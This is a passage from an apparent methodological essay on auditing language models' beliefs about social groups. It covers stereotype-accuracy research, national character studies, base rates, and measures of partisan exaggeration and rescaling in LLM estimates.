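Critics object that the conclusion depends on the definition of accuracy, and that a correlation of 0.40 is a low standard. Jussim answers that psychologists conventionally call an effect of that size large. He argues that anyone who dismisses 0.40 as poor accuracy in ordinary people should be just as unimpressed by most of the hypotheses psychologists publish. He adds that, by a standard conversion, 0.40 means people are right about 70% of the time.

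Jussim is right about the double standard, but that doesn't make the estimates good. Most effect sizes in social psychology measure how strongly one thing is related to another, and a weak relation can still be important. An accuracy correlation compares estimates of a quantity with the quantity itself, and a thermometer whose readings correlated with the temperature at 0.40 would be of little use. The 70% figure comes from adding half the correlation to 50%, which works when the estimates and the real figures are both split evenly into high and low. If both follow a bell curve, a person whose estimates correlate with the real figures at 0.40 would put about 63% of pairs of groups in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

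The limit for percentages is too generous when an attribute is rare. If 2% of a group have committed a certain crime, an estimate of 11% counts as accurate, although it is more than five times the true figure. An auditor can avoid arguments about thresholds by reporting the size of each error.

### What averaging does to a correlation

Averaging many people's answers raises the correlation because their errors partly cancel. If each student's answers have a correlation of 0.40 with the real figures, and the 30 students' errors are unrelated, the class average would have a correlation of about 0.92. A reader who saw only the 0.92 might think that each student was well informed.

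Jussim attributes the accuracy of consensual stereotypes to this "wisdom of crowds". He thinks it suggests that the beliefs people share are mostly knowledge rather than cultural myth. Averaging can't produce a correlation if nobody knows anything, so the high correlations do show that the students' estimates contain real information.

But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If half the variance in the students' errors came from a mistake they all shared, the class average would have a correlation of about 0.52 instead of 0.92, and adding more students would hardly help. News coverage that gives everyone the same wrong impression could cause such a mistake.

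A correlation can also be high because people know which attributes are common in almost any group. Most people know, for example, that finishing school is more common than being unemployed. Suppose that four attributes apply to 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% of one group, and to 80%, 70%, 20% and 15% of another. If someone estimates 85%, 65%, 25% and 12% for both groups, their estimates have a correlation of about 0.99 with the true figures for each, even though they see no difference between the groups. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the estimated differences or ratios between groups. In the 1978 study, Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt measured representativeness by dividing each person's estimate for Black Americans by the same person's estimate for all Americans.

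### Which beliefs get tested

Researchers can test a belief's accuracy only if they have something to compare it with. Governments collect figures on education, work and welfare, but not on which groups are cunning or disloyal, so the beliefs in these studies may be more accurate than stereotypes in general. Two studies that Jussim and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Danes estimated quite accurately how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance, which official records cover. In Finland, people's beliefs about the values of different ethnic groups had little accuracy. The two studies also differed in many other ways, so they can't settle the matter.

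Jussim replies that critics need data too, since nobody has shown that the untested stereotypes are mostly false. For decades, he says, psychologists called stereotypes inaccurate without citing a single study that had tested their accuracy. But in a later note to *Why Accuracy Dominates Bias and Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, he warns readers not to assume that a particular belief is correct because research has found many others accurate. He also acknowledges that people often greatly overestimate what share of the US population belongs to various minorities, and says that most stereotype research doesn't cover beliefs of this kind.

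An auditor faces the same limits. If a model's estimates for 50 occupations match the labour statistics, that is evidence that its estimates for other occupations are accurate, but much weaker evidence that its description of an ethnic group as "hot-blooded" has any basis.

### National character

Beliefs about the personalities of nations are the main exception to Jussim's pattern. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales, such as one from "anxious, nervous, worrying" to "at ease, calm, relaxed". Each scale matched a trait in a standard personality test, so the researchers could compare the descriptions with people's actual scores. Those scores came from ratings of 11,479 people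 in 47 cultures by someone who knew them, and from self-reports by 25,732 people in 30 cultures.

The beliefs and the scores were almost unrelated. Terracciano and colleagues correlated them across cultures for each of the 30 traits and five broader factors, using each kind of score separately. The median of the 70 correlations was 0.04, and five of the 11 statistically significant ones were negative. They also checked whether people in each culture had described their own overall profile correctly, and the description matched both the ratings and the self-reports only in Poland.

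The perceived differences were also far too large. On a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, students described the typical German-speaking Swiss as 28 points more conscientious than the typical Indonesian. In the ratings of real people, no two cultures were more than 8 points apart.

This study also helps to answer the objection about averaging. Two people describing the same culture barely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.17 between individual raters. Averaging the descriptions from each culture's raters, of whom there were 81 on average, gave a median reliability of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were therefore a precise measure of what people believed, but they still had almost no relation to the measured traits.

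Critics of the study questioned the personality scores instead of the beliefs. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues argued that people rate themselves against those around them. A Japanese person asked how organised she is compares herself with other Japanese people, and a Canadian with other Canadians. If everyone in a very organised country does this, the country's average score will look ordinary. Friends who rate them will probably make the same comparison, so agreement between the two sets of ratings wouldn't solve the problem.

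McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) replied in detail in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, which Jussim co-authored although its conclusion went against his general case. They pointed out that if people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country would have the same average, and any remaining differences would be random and would not recur across studies. But averages from three sets of personality data did correlate across cultures, with a median correlation of 0.52. Heine and colleagues had accepted that people use other standards as well. McCrae and colleagues argued that if people compared themselves only partly with compatriots, the differences between countries would shrink but their order would stay much the same, and a correlation depends mostly on the order.

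McCrae and colleagues also noted that some questions, such as whether someone has ever literally jumped for joy, don't seem to need a comparison group. They cited another study in which people in 21 cultures applied similar standards when rating the same fictional characters for conscientiousness. Nobody had run that test for the other four broad personality factors, and McCrae and colleagues acknowledged that their arguments were not definitive.

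Their best argument concerns Canada and the United States. Stereotypes make Canadians modest and Americans arrogant, and the two stereotyped profiles are negatively correlated (−0.53), while the measured profiles are similar (0.66). Heine and colleagues had suggested that neighbouring countries get similar scores because they share standards of comparison. But if Canadians and Americans use the same standards and get similar scores, their real personalities must be similar too, and at least one of the stereotypes is wrong. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes a similar case in Italy, where people believe that southerners are warm and northerners cold and organised, yet ratings of real people from the two regions show no difference.

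McCrae and colleagues then repeated the test with 3,323 people in 26 cultures. Each participant described a typical person of a stated age and sex, because otherwise one might picture a young woman and another an old man. The new descriptions broadly agreed with the old ones but were again only weakly related to personality scores. Of 105 correlations, 19 were significant, compared with about five expected by chance. A bad questionnaire probably doesn't explain the weak relationship, because age and gender stereotypes recorded with the same questionnaire did match measured differences. Jussim later wrote that the new analysis dealt with problems he had raised about the first study, and that the finding of no accuracy held up.

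However, Heine and colleagues found that perceptions of how conscientious each nation is closely matched behaviour, such as how fast people walk and how accurate public clocks are. This could mean that the stereotypes are right and the personality tests wrong. But wealth could also explain the match, because pace of life tends to rise with a country's wealth and people may assume that rich nations are hard-working. The dispute remains open for conscientiousness, but the Canadian and Italian cases are hard to explain unless some national stereotypes are false.

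If these stereotypes don't come from personality, they may come from language. In a passage quoted in Discover's *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, McCrae and colleagues report that people in hot countries have a reputation for warm personalities, apparently because of the metaphor. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* linked the stereotypes of Canadians and Americans to the words each nation uses on Twitter. This possibility is especially relevant to an auditor because a model trained on such text could learn the same contrast in words and describe it as a difference in personality.

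### Can an accurate generalisation be faulty?

Some philosophers hold that stereotypes are false by definition. Erin Beeghly (2021), in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, rejects this "falsity hypothesis", partly because, as Jussim also argues, some stereotypes are accurate. Beeghly concludes that critics need another account of what is wrong with accurate stereotypes, not that such stereotypes are harmless.

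Jessie Munton argues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that a statistical belief comes with assumptions, often unstated, about where and when the statistic will continue to hold. Those assumptions can be wrong even when the statistic is right. Someone may know that about 87% of US registered nurses are women, but wrongly expect the same share in a country where most nurses are men, or assume that the US share would stay the same if pay or training changed. Beliefs about any statistic can have this flaw, including statistics with no moral significance. An auditor can test for it by changing the place, year or circumstances in a question.

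Tamar Szabó Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) considers the problems that knowing such statistics can cause. It opens with the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, as were many of the club's attendants, but the attendants wore uniforms and he did not, so she had better evidence than his race. Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society divided by race face a dilemma. They can avoid learning how groups differ and be less well informed, or they can learn it and work to keep the resulting associations from distorting their judgement.

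In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu (2019) objects to stereotyping on moral grounds. Suppose a waiter has good statistical evidence that Black diners tip less than average, and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu argues that the waiter wrongs the diner by believing this, even if the evidence supports it and the prediction comes true. In a society shaped by racism, the available evidence may favour racist beliefs, so Basu thinks beliefs should meet moral standards as well as standards of evidence. Opponents reply that people can't choose what to believe and that only evidence should count. They can say that any wrong lies in how the waiter treats the diner rather than in the belief.

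A test can detect the errors Munton objects to, but no labour statistic or survey could show whether the waiter in Basu's example has wronged the diner. An auditor who accepts Basu's view might want a model to decline such predictions, but should report that as a normative standard and not mark an accurate estimate as false.

### The cost of ignoring base rates

The strongest reply to these objections is that ignoring group statistics also causes errors. A base rate is how common something is in a group before anyone knows more about a particular member. Suppose that a disease affects 2% of one group and 0.2% of another group of the same size. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. For a person who tests positive, the probability of having the disease is

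(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

in the first group, and about 3.5% in the second. A doctor who refused to consider the group would have to use the overall rate of 1.1% and would tell everyone with a positive test that their risk was about 17%. That is too low for one group and almost five times too high for the other.

Jussim and colleagues apply this reasoning, known as Bayes's theorem, to everyday judgements of people. When the facts about a person are incomplete, combining them with an accurate figure for the person's group should reduce errors on average. The group figure matters less as the individuating information (facts about the person, beyond group membership, that bear on the judgement) improves. Someone who knows that a man is 5 feet 5 inches tall doesn't need the average height of men to judge his height, and a biopsy that settled the diagnosis would make the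 patient's group irrelevant.

In one study, students predicted the habits and preferences of people who lived in a "hippie" or a "preppy" student house, and their predictions were right more often when they followed the stereotype. Jussim says that most of the few studies on whether stereotypes make such predictions more accurate have similar results, but that there are too few for a general conclusion.

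Always guessing that a US nurse is a woman improves accuracy overall, but it is wrong about every male nurse. A study of how people judge sexual orientation found a similar trade-off. Conservatives, who relied more on stereotypes of gay men, were more accurate about men who fit the stereotypes, while liberals were more accurate about men who didn't.

People can also confuse whether a stereotype is accurate with whether using it is permitted. Jussim and two co-editors argued in 1995 that relying on an accurate stereotype could improve judgements of individuals. The psychologist Susan Fiske took them to mean that employers may use group membership to choose between two equally good applicants, and said this conflicts with US civil rights law. Jussim and colleagues object that the 1995 argument wasn't about the law. Their defence is sound, but it doesn't show that an employer has the right to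 use a base rate, even if doing so would improve a prediction.

### What carries over to language models

A model's answer is more like the average of many people's estimates than like one person's estimate, because the model learned from text by a very large number of people. Their individual mistakes partly cancel, so the model can reach a high correlation fairly easily. An auditor should therefore compare it with consensual scores. For US racial groups, a model with a correlation of 0.60 would score higher than the typical person in Jussim and colleagues' review (a little above 0.40) but lower than the average for groups of people (at least 0.70). Ideally, the auditor would ask a sample of people the same questions and average their answers.

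Averaging leaves the errors that many writers share, which are the ones an auditor of discourse framing most wants to find. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times won't remove them either. Repetition reduces random variation in the answers, but every answer draws on the same training text. The national character studies show that a shared belief can be very consistent and still have almost no relation to the criterion.

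Even a perfect estimate for a group doesn't justify applying it to an individual. A model may correctly estimate the share of women among nurses but still get a particular nurse's gender wrong by failing to account for a name or pronoun in the prompt, much as the woman at the club ignored the missing uniform. It may also use a relevant base rate correctly where the law or the user's instructions forbid using it. A test of group estimates would detect neither the reasoning error nor the rule violation.

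An accurate figure for a difference between groups is not evidence of why the difference exists. McCrae and colleagues define the accuracy of people's stereotypes as agreement with a group's measured characteristics, and they leave out beliefs about biological, historical or social causes. An auditor should likewise score a model's figure separately from any explanation the model gives with it.

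## Testing for exaggeration in beliefs about parties and opinions

In Jussim's review, Americans were usually right about the direction of the differences between Democrats and Republicans but overstated their size. Language models may do the same. To find out, an auditor has to measure exaggeration and separate it from errors that can look like it.

### Why people overweight what sets a group apart

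In *Stereotypes* (2016), the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people come to exaggerate differences between groups. It is based on representativeness, the ratio of an attribute's frequency in one group to its frequency in another. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with under 2% of people worldwide, so the ratio is at least five. Red hair therefore comes to mind quickly when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how many Irish people have it. Psychologists say such a belief has a "kernel of truth" because it exaggerates a real difference.

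In one version of the model, a person multiplies the real share of each type by its representativeness raised to a power, θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is 0, the person's belief is accurate. Suppose θ is 1, and 10% of Irish people and 2% of the comparison group have red hair. Red hair gets a weight of 0.10 × (0.10/0.02) = 0.5, and other colours get 0.90 × (0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.83. The person would believe that 0.5/(0.5 + 0.83), or about 38%, of Irish people have red hair.

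The model predicts the largest errors when two groups are similar and differ mostly in something rare. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of Florida, which people associate with the elderly. Its age distribution is close to that of the whole United States, and only about 17% of its residents are over 65. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in that age group, so the elderly dominate people's impression of the state. When groups are very different, the distinctive type is often also the most common, and the stereotype is fairly accurate, as with the belief that Swedes are blond.

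Exaggerated beliefs about a group should also change with the comparison group. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues showed people the same group of everyday objects next to different comparison groups. When the comparison made some type of object distinctive, people gave higher estimates of that type's share of the unchanged group. An auditor can try this with a model by mentioning Utah in one conversation and Maine in another, then asking in each for the share of Floridians over 65, which is the same whichever state was mentioned.

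### A formula for exaggeration

For attributes measured on a scale, such as political positions, the model leads to a simple formula:

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

γ (gamma) measures how far the prediction is from the group's real mean, in the direction away from the other group, as a fraction of the real gap between the groups. Suppose Republicans' real mean on a seven-point scale is 5, Democrats' is 3, and a model predicts 6 for Republicans. Then γ = (6 − 5)/(5 − 3) = 0.5. An accurate prediction has a γ of 0, and a prediction too close to the other group has a negative γ.

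If γ is also 0.5 for Democrats, the model predicts 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 for them. The predicted gap is then 4 points, twice the real one. In general, when γ is the same for both groups, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real gap.

An auditor should calculate γ for both groups, because one value alone can't distinguish exaggeration from an elevation error. A model that predicted 6 for Republicans and 4 for Democrats would have a γ of 0.5 for Republicans and −0.5 for Democrats. Its gap between the parties would be correct, but both estimates would be a point too high.

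### Where models and voters place the parties

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to six models. Their data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves and the two main parties on scales for issues such as health insurance and defence spending. They used ten issues, nine with seven-point scales and one with a four-point scale. They asked each model 20 times per issue where it would place each party, and compared the answers with the average positions that Republicans and Democrats had given for themselves.

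| Source of the prediction | Average γ over the issues | Standard deviation across issues |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 |

Every model has a higher average γ than the survey respondents, but γ varies so widely that the averages alone are weak evidence. Much of the variation comes from dividing by small gaps between Republicans and Democrats. On women's rights, the two groups placed themselves only 0.27 points apart. Respondents put the Republican Party 0.91 points above Republicans' own average, which makes γ more than 3. Without that issue, the respondents' average γ would fall from 0.44 to 0.13.

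GPT-4's γ was higher than the respondents' on every issue except women's rights, or nine of the ten. The median γ was 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for the respondents.

These values of γ cover only Republicans, so they don't show all of the error. On the scale for one issue, 1 means that the government should make sure everyone has a job and a good standard of living, and 7 means that it should let people get ahead on their own.

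| Government's role in jobs and living standards | Republican | Democratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own positions | 5.11 | 3.66 | 1.45 |
| Respondents' placement of the parties | 5.01 | 3.13 | 1.88 |
| GPT-4's placement of the parties | 5.95 | 2.05 | 3.90 |

The respondents didn't exaggerate when judging Republicans (γ = −0.07), but they put the Democratic Party half a point to the left of Democratic voters. GPT-4's γ was 0.58 for Republicans and 1.11 for Democrats. The published figure shows its error for Republicans, which is the smaller of the two.

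A more serious problem is that the criterion uses voters' placements of themselves, whereas the models placed the party. A party's politicians and programme may be further from the centre than its average voter, so GPT-4 could be right to put the Republican Party near 6 even though Republican voters average 5.11. A γ of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 exaggerates.

This objection doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4 and the survey respondents, because the survey also asked respondents to place the party. Wherever the parties really stand, GPT-4 usually put Republicans further from Democratic voters than the public did. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 or the public was closer to the parties' real positions.

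A mismatch in dates weakens even this comparison. The survey data combine many years, and respondents described the parties as they were at the time, but the prompts didn't name a year. If the parties have moved apart, GPT-4 could describe the recent parties correctly and its descriptions would still look more extreme than those from earlier decades. An auditor can avoid both problems by asking the model where the average person who identified as a Republican in 2020 would place themselves, then comparing its answer only with Republicans' self-placements from that year.

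Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts meant to reduce exaggeration. One warned the model against overweighting distinctive attributes, one asked for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer and asked for a revision. They measured the effect with a different quantity, κ (kappa). To calculate it, they found the scale position most distinctive of one party in the model's answers and divided that position's frequency for the party by its frequency for the other party. They then divided this ratio by the real share of the party's voters at that position. GPT-4's average κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt. Qwen's barely changed from 11, and the warning raised Llama 3's from 11 to 17.

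κ can fall without the model exaggerating less. If a model places Republicans at 5 every time and Democrats at 4 every time, the ratio of frequencies is as extreme as it would be at 7 and 1. The prompts may have brought the model's placements of the parties closer together or just made its answers more varied. Recalculating γ with each prompt would show which happened.

### When a person's politics explains too much

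A model can also exaggerate when it answers as an individual voter. Researchers and companies increasingly use models in place of survey respondents, by describing a person and asking the model how that person would answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers US attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries.

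For each question, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as sex or political views explains. This share is 0% if knowing the characteristic doesn't help predict a person's answer and 100% if it determines the answer. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models' answers.

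In the single-answer tests on US attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the differences between demographic groups by a median of about 8 percentage points. Nearly all its errors were exaggerations, and it overstated the role of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did. In one extreme case, a question about whether the government or individuals should provide for people, education groups differed by under 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the model's answers.

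Part of the excess may come from asking for one answer per person. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Political views then explain only 4% of the variation. A model with accurate estimates of these percentages that gave the most likely answer for each person would have every conservative agree and every liberal disagree, so political views would explain 100%. This is the typical-case problem again, and it could occur without any false belief about either group.

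Chen and colleagues also asked the models for the probability of each answer, which should remove the problem if the calculation keeps the spread within each set of probabilities. Sonnet's median excess was about 10 points on both the US and the international questions, much as before. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 14 points to 5 on the international questions. So the form of the request seems to account for some of the exaggeration in some models, but not all of it.

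Newer models have the same problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographic details, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real respondents' answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested in October 2026, had the highest figure. Within each party, its answers varied less than half as much as people's. But GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each respondent in one reply, which may have made those answers more consistent with each other.

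The opinions were also too closely linked. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar pattern in 14,000 simulated Europeans, whose answers to 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real people they were based on.

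Making a model's answers more random lowers these correlations without making its beliefs more accurate. Bang and colleagues tried longer life stories, instructions to be diverse, and higher sampling temperatures, which make a model choose less likely words more often. The correlations fell, but in one model the simulated people then gave different answers when asked the same question twice. They were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people questioned ten days apart. An auditor who compares correlations should therefore ask each question at least twice to check that a low correlation isn't just noise.

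Models also make political errors that aren't exaggerations. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose friends for 100 simulated Americans from a list of the others, then compared the friends' parties with what real respondents had said about their friends and family. Three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The other two mostly gave everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends, which is closer to an elevation error. Some mismatch would be likely even with a perfect model, because choosing friends from a list of strangers differs from reporting existing friends and relatives.

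### Answering as a Republican or predicting Republicans' answers

A belief can exaggerate a difference between groups only if the difference is real. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, chose a task in which the groups hardly differed. They showed people inkblots and abstract paintings and asked what objects, concepts and feelings came to mind. About 300 people answered for themselves. For each of five pairs of groups, including Republicans and Democrats, another 300 predicted how members of each group would answer. GPT-4o mini and a Llama 3.2 model also gave both kinds of response, first answering as a member of a group ("You are a Republican") and then predicting the answers of each group's members.

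Zhao and colleagues then gave the words to a model and asked it to guess which group they came from. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini guessed correctly for the two parties. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Who produced the words | Answering as a group member | Predicting a group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% |

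Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures. People predicted some difference between the parties, and the models predicted a much larger one. GPT-4o mini exaggerated the difference only when predicting how party members would answer. When it answered as a Republican and as a Democrat, the two sets of answers were almost impossible to tell apart. An auditor who used only one of these two tasks would have either missed the stereotype or assumed that it affected everything the model did.

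Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", because the predicted differences didn't come from real ones. The real gap in the formula is close to zero, so γ is meaningless, and the auditor should report the size of the predicted gap instead.

However, the prediction task invited stereotypes by falsely telling people and models that research had found significant differences between the groups. That doesn't explain why the models predicted larger differences than people did, but repetition might explain part of it. Each model answered the same prompt 80 times for each picture, and its answers varied less than those of hundreds of people, which makes them easier to sort. Both models are also small and old.

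### Auditing a link between two ideas

Many political associations are between two opinions rather than between a group and a trait. For example, a model might predict that someone who supports a carbon tax also supports stricter gun laws. To check this, the auditor needs a survey in which the same people answered questions about both policies. Two separate polls would show how popular each opinion is but not how often people hold both.

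Suppose a survey of 1,000 people gives these invented results.

| | Supports stricter gun laws | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a carbon tax | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Doesn't | 360 | 340 | 700 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Among supporters of a carbon tax, 80% support stricter gun laws (240 of 300), compared with 51% of everyone else (360 of 700), so the real gap is 29 points. But only 40% of those who support stricter gun laws support a carbon tax (240 of 600). The auditor therefore has to state whether a claim is about supporters of a carbon tax or supporters of stricter gun laws.

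The auditor then asks the model for both percentages, naming the country and year and using the survey's wording. Suppose one model estimates 95% for supporters of the tax and 30% for everyone else. Its gap of 65 points is more than twice the real one, so it exaggerates the link. A second model estimates 90% and 61%, which overstates support for gun laws by ten points in both groups but gets the gap between them right. If the auditor had asked only about supporters of the tax, both models would have seemed to exaggerate the link.

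The auditor can also check whether the model's answers are consistent with its estimates of the overall shares. If the first model estimates that 30% of people support the tax, its answers imply that 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 30% = 49.5% support stricter gun laws. If it separately estimated 60%, the auditor could not treat all of its answers as parts of one belief.

The two opinions may also be linked only because both are associated with party. To check this, the auditor can repeat the comparison separately among Democrats and Republicans. If the link almost disappears within each party in the survey but stays strong in the model's estimates, the model exaggerates how closely the opinions are linked among people in the same party. The survey has to be large enough to make this comparison. With 300 supporters of the tax, the margin of error on the 80% is about 4.5 points, and it would be wider within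 each party because there would be fewer supporters in each group.

Asking the model for percentages is better than having it play hundreds of voters. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4o mini and 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each question and each of 20 groups defined by race, sex and ideology, the study asked the model to answer as one member 20 times, and separately asked it once for the whole distribution of answers. The direct request was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The role-played answers also varied far too little, while the direct estimates had nearly the right spread. The study didn't define groups by another opinion, so an auditor should check that the advantage holds for groups defined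 that way.

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use one opinion to predict another. They gave nine small open models information about 5,775 users of a debate website and asked whether each user would agree with a new statement. The models' macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "agree" and "disagree", averaged 50.5% with no information about the user, 56.0% with demographic details, 56.5% with the user's earlier opinions and 57.8% with both. Earlier opinions did no better than demographics in politics but helped much more on subjects such as cars and travel.

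The gains were small, but their size doesn't indicate whether the models overstate the links. In the example above, a model that predicts "agree" for every supporter of a carbon tax would be right 80% of the time, whether it would estimate the share who agree at 80% or 99%. Models' estimates for whole groups may also be better than their predictions for individuals. Bang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ma and Powell in which models predicted the associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well at the aggregate level.

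### When uncertainty looks like prejudice

A high estimate for a small group can come from uncertainty rather than exaggeration. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) proposes that people who are unsure of a percentage pull their answer towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, whatever they feel about them. This is simpler than the common explanation that Americans overestimate minorities because they fear these groups or see too much of them in the media.

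A simple version of this rule, known as rescaling, takes the odds that a person belongs to the group, raises them to a power between 0 and 1, and turns the result back into a percentage. A lower power pulls the result closer to 50%. The table applies the rule, with a power of 0.25, to the average estimates from polls by the survey firm YouGov.

| Group | Real share of US adults | Average estimate | Estimate predicted by rescaling |
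|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Muslims | 1% | 27% | 24% |
| Gays and lesbians | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexuals | 4% | 29% | 31% |
| Black Americans | 12% | 41% | 38% |

The power was chosen here to fit these five groups, so the close match isn't an independent test. But the rule uses only each group's size, and it comes within three points for all five. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary for the Psychonomic Society, Weisberg reports that the data Landy and colleagues analysed gave no evidence of topic-specific bias beyond what rescaling predicts. In *Quirks of cognition*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) give the same kind of explanation for why Americans overestimate the size of several racial and religious minorities and of the immigrant population.

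Rescaling and exaggeration can produce the same error for one group. For example, both make people overestimate how many Irish people have red hair. The next table shows how their effects on the comparison group differ, using an invented opinion, a power of 0.5 for rescaling, and a θ of 0.5 for exaggeration.

| Attribute | Real shares | After rescaling | After exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red hair, Irish people and others | 10% and 2% | 25% and 12.5% | 21% and 0.9% |
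| An opinion, party X and party Y | 80% and 60% | 67% and 55% | 87% and 48% |

Someone who rescales overestimates how common red hair is in both groups, while someone who exaggerates overestimates it among the Irish and underestimates it among everyone else. Rescaling makes the parties look closer together on the opinion, and exaggeration makes them look further apart.

The gap in percentage points can mislead when an attribute is rare. Rescaling widens the gap for red hair from 8 points to 12.5, which looks like exaggeration. The odds ratio (the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other) avoids this problem because rescaling always moves it towards 1 and exaggeration always moves it away from 1. For red hair, it is 5.4 in reality, 2.3 after rescaling and about 30 after exaggeration.

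Rescaling, which pulls estimates towards the middle, would have brought the two parties closer together on the seven-point jobs question. GPT-4 moved them apart, so rescaling can't explain its answers there. Rescaling is a more plausible explanation when a model overestimates the size of a small group. The research on rescaling concerns people, but a model could learn people's estimates from text, or give middling answers when it lacks the figure.

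A model may do both, in which case the two errors partly cancel. With estimates for many attributes, the auditor can separate them by fitting

log-odds of the estimate = *w* × log-odds of the real share + θ × (log-odds of the real share − log-odds of the other group's real share)

A *w* below 1 indicates rescaling, and a θ above 0 indicates exaggeration. The auditor can add a constant to capture any elevation error. The list should include common and rare attributes, and subjects with little political meaning, such as the left-handed people and pet owners among YouGov's 43 groups. If a model overestimates the share of left-handed people as much as that of an equally small religious minority, its error about the minority gives no reason to suspect prejudice. If it overestimates the minority's share by much more, rescaling can't explain the difference.

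## Separating what the training text says from what is true

Comparing a model's estimates with real figures can show that it exaggerates how much two parties differ on an attribute, but not whether it learned the exaggeration from its training text. To find out, an auditor also has to measure how often that text pairs each party with the attribute.

### World, text and answer

For each item, such as an occupation, the auditor collects the real figure (*W*, for world), the text frequency (*C*, for corpus, meaning a collection of text) and the model's answer (*M*). All three should be on the same scale. For women in different occupations, *W* could be the share of workers who are women, *C* the share of gendered mentions of the occupation that are female, and *M* the model's estimate of the share of women. The auditor then finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make this equation fit the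 items best:

*M* = *a* + *bW* + *cC*

Here *b* is how much the answer rises when the real figure is one point higher and the text frequency is the same. *c* is how much it rises when the text frequency is one point higher and the real figure is the same. Adding the same amount to every answer changes only *a*.

The four items in this example are invented.

| Item | Real figure, *W* | Text frequency, *C* | Model's answer, *M* |
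|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Q | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| R | 80% | 20% | 44% |
| S | 80% | 80% | 74% |

From P to R, the real figure rises by 60 points, the text frequency stays the same and the answer rises by 18 points, so *b* = 18/60 = 0.3. From P to Q, the real figure stays the same, the text frequency rises by 60 points and the answer rises by 30 points, so *c* = 30/60 = 0.5. The answers fit *M* = 10 + 0.3*W* + 0.5*C* exactly.

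If the auditor had tested only P and S, where the world and the text agree, the results could not have separated *b* from *c*. The answer rises by 48 points as the real figure rises by 60, a slope of 0.8, and neither answer is off by more than six points, so the model would appear to track reality and slightly understate differences. But any *b* and *c* that add up to 0.8 would produce the same two answers, including a *b* of 0 and a *c* of 0.8. Only Q and R distinguish these possibilities, and on them the model is off by 36 points each time and puts the two items in the wrong order.

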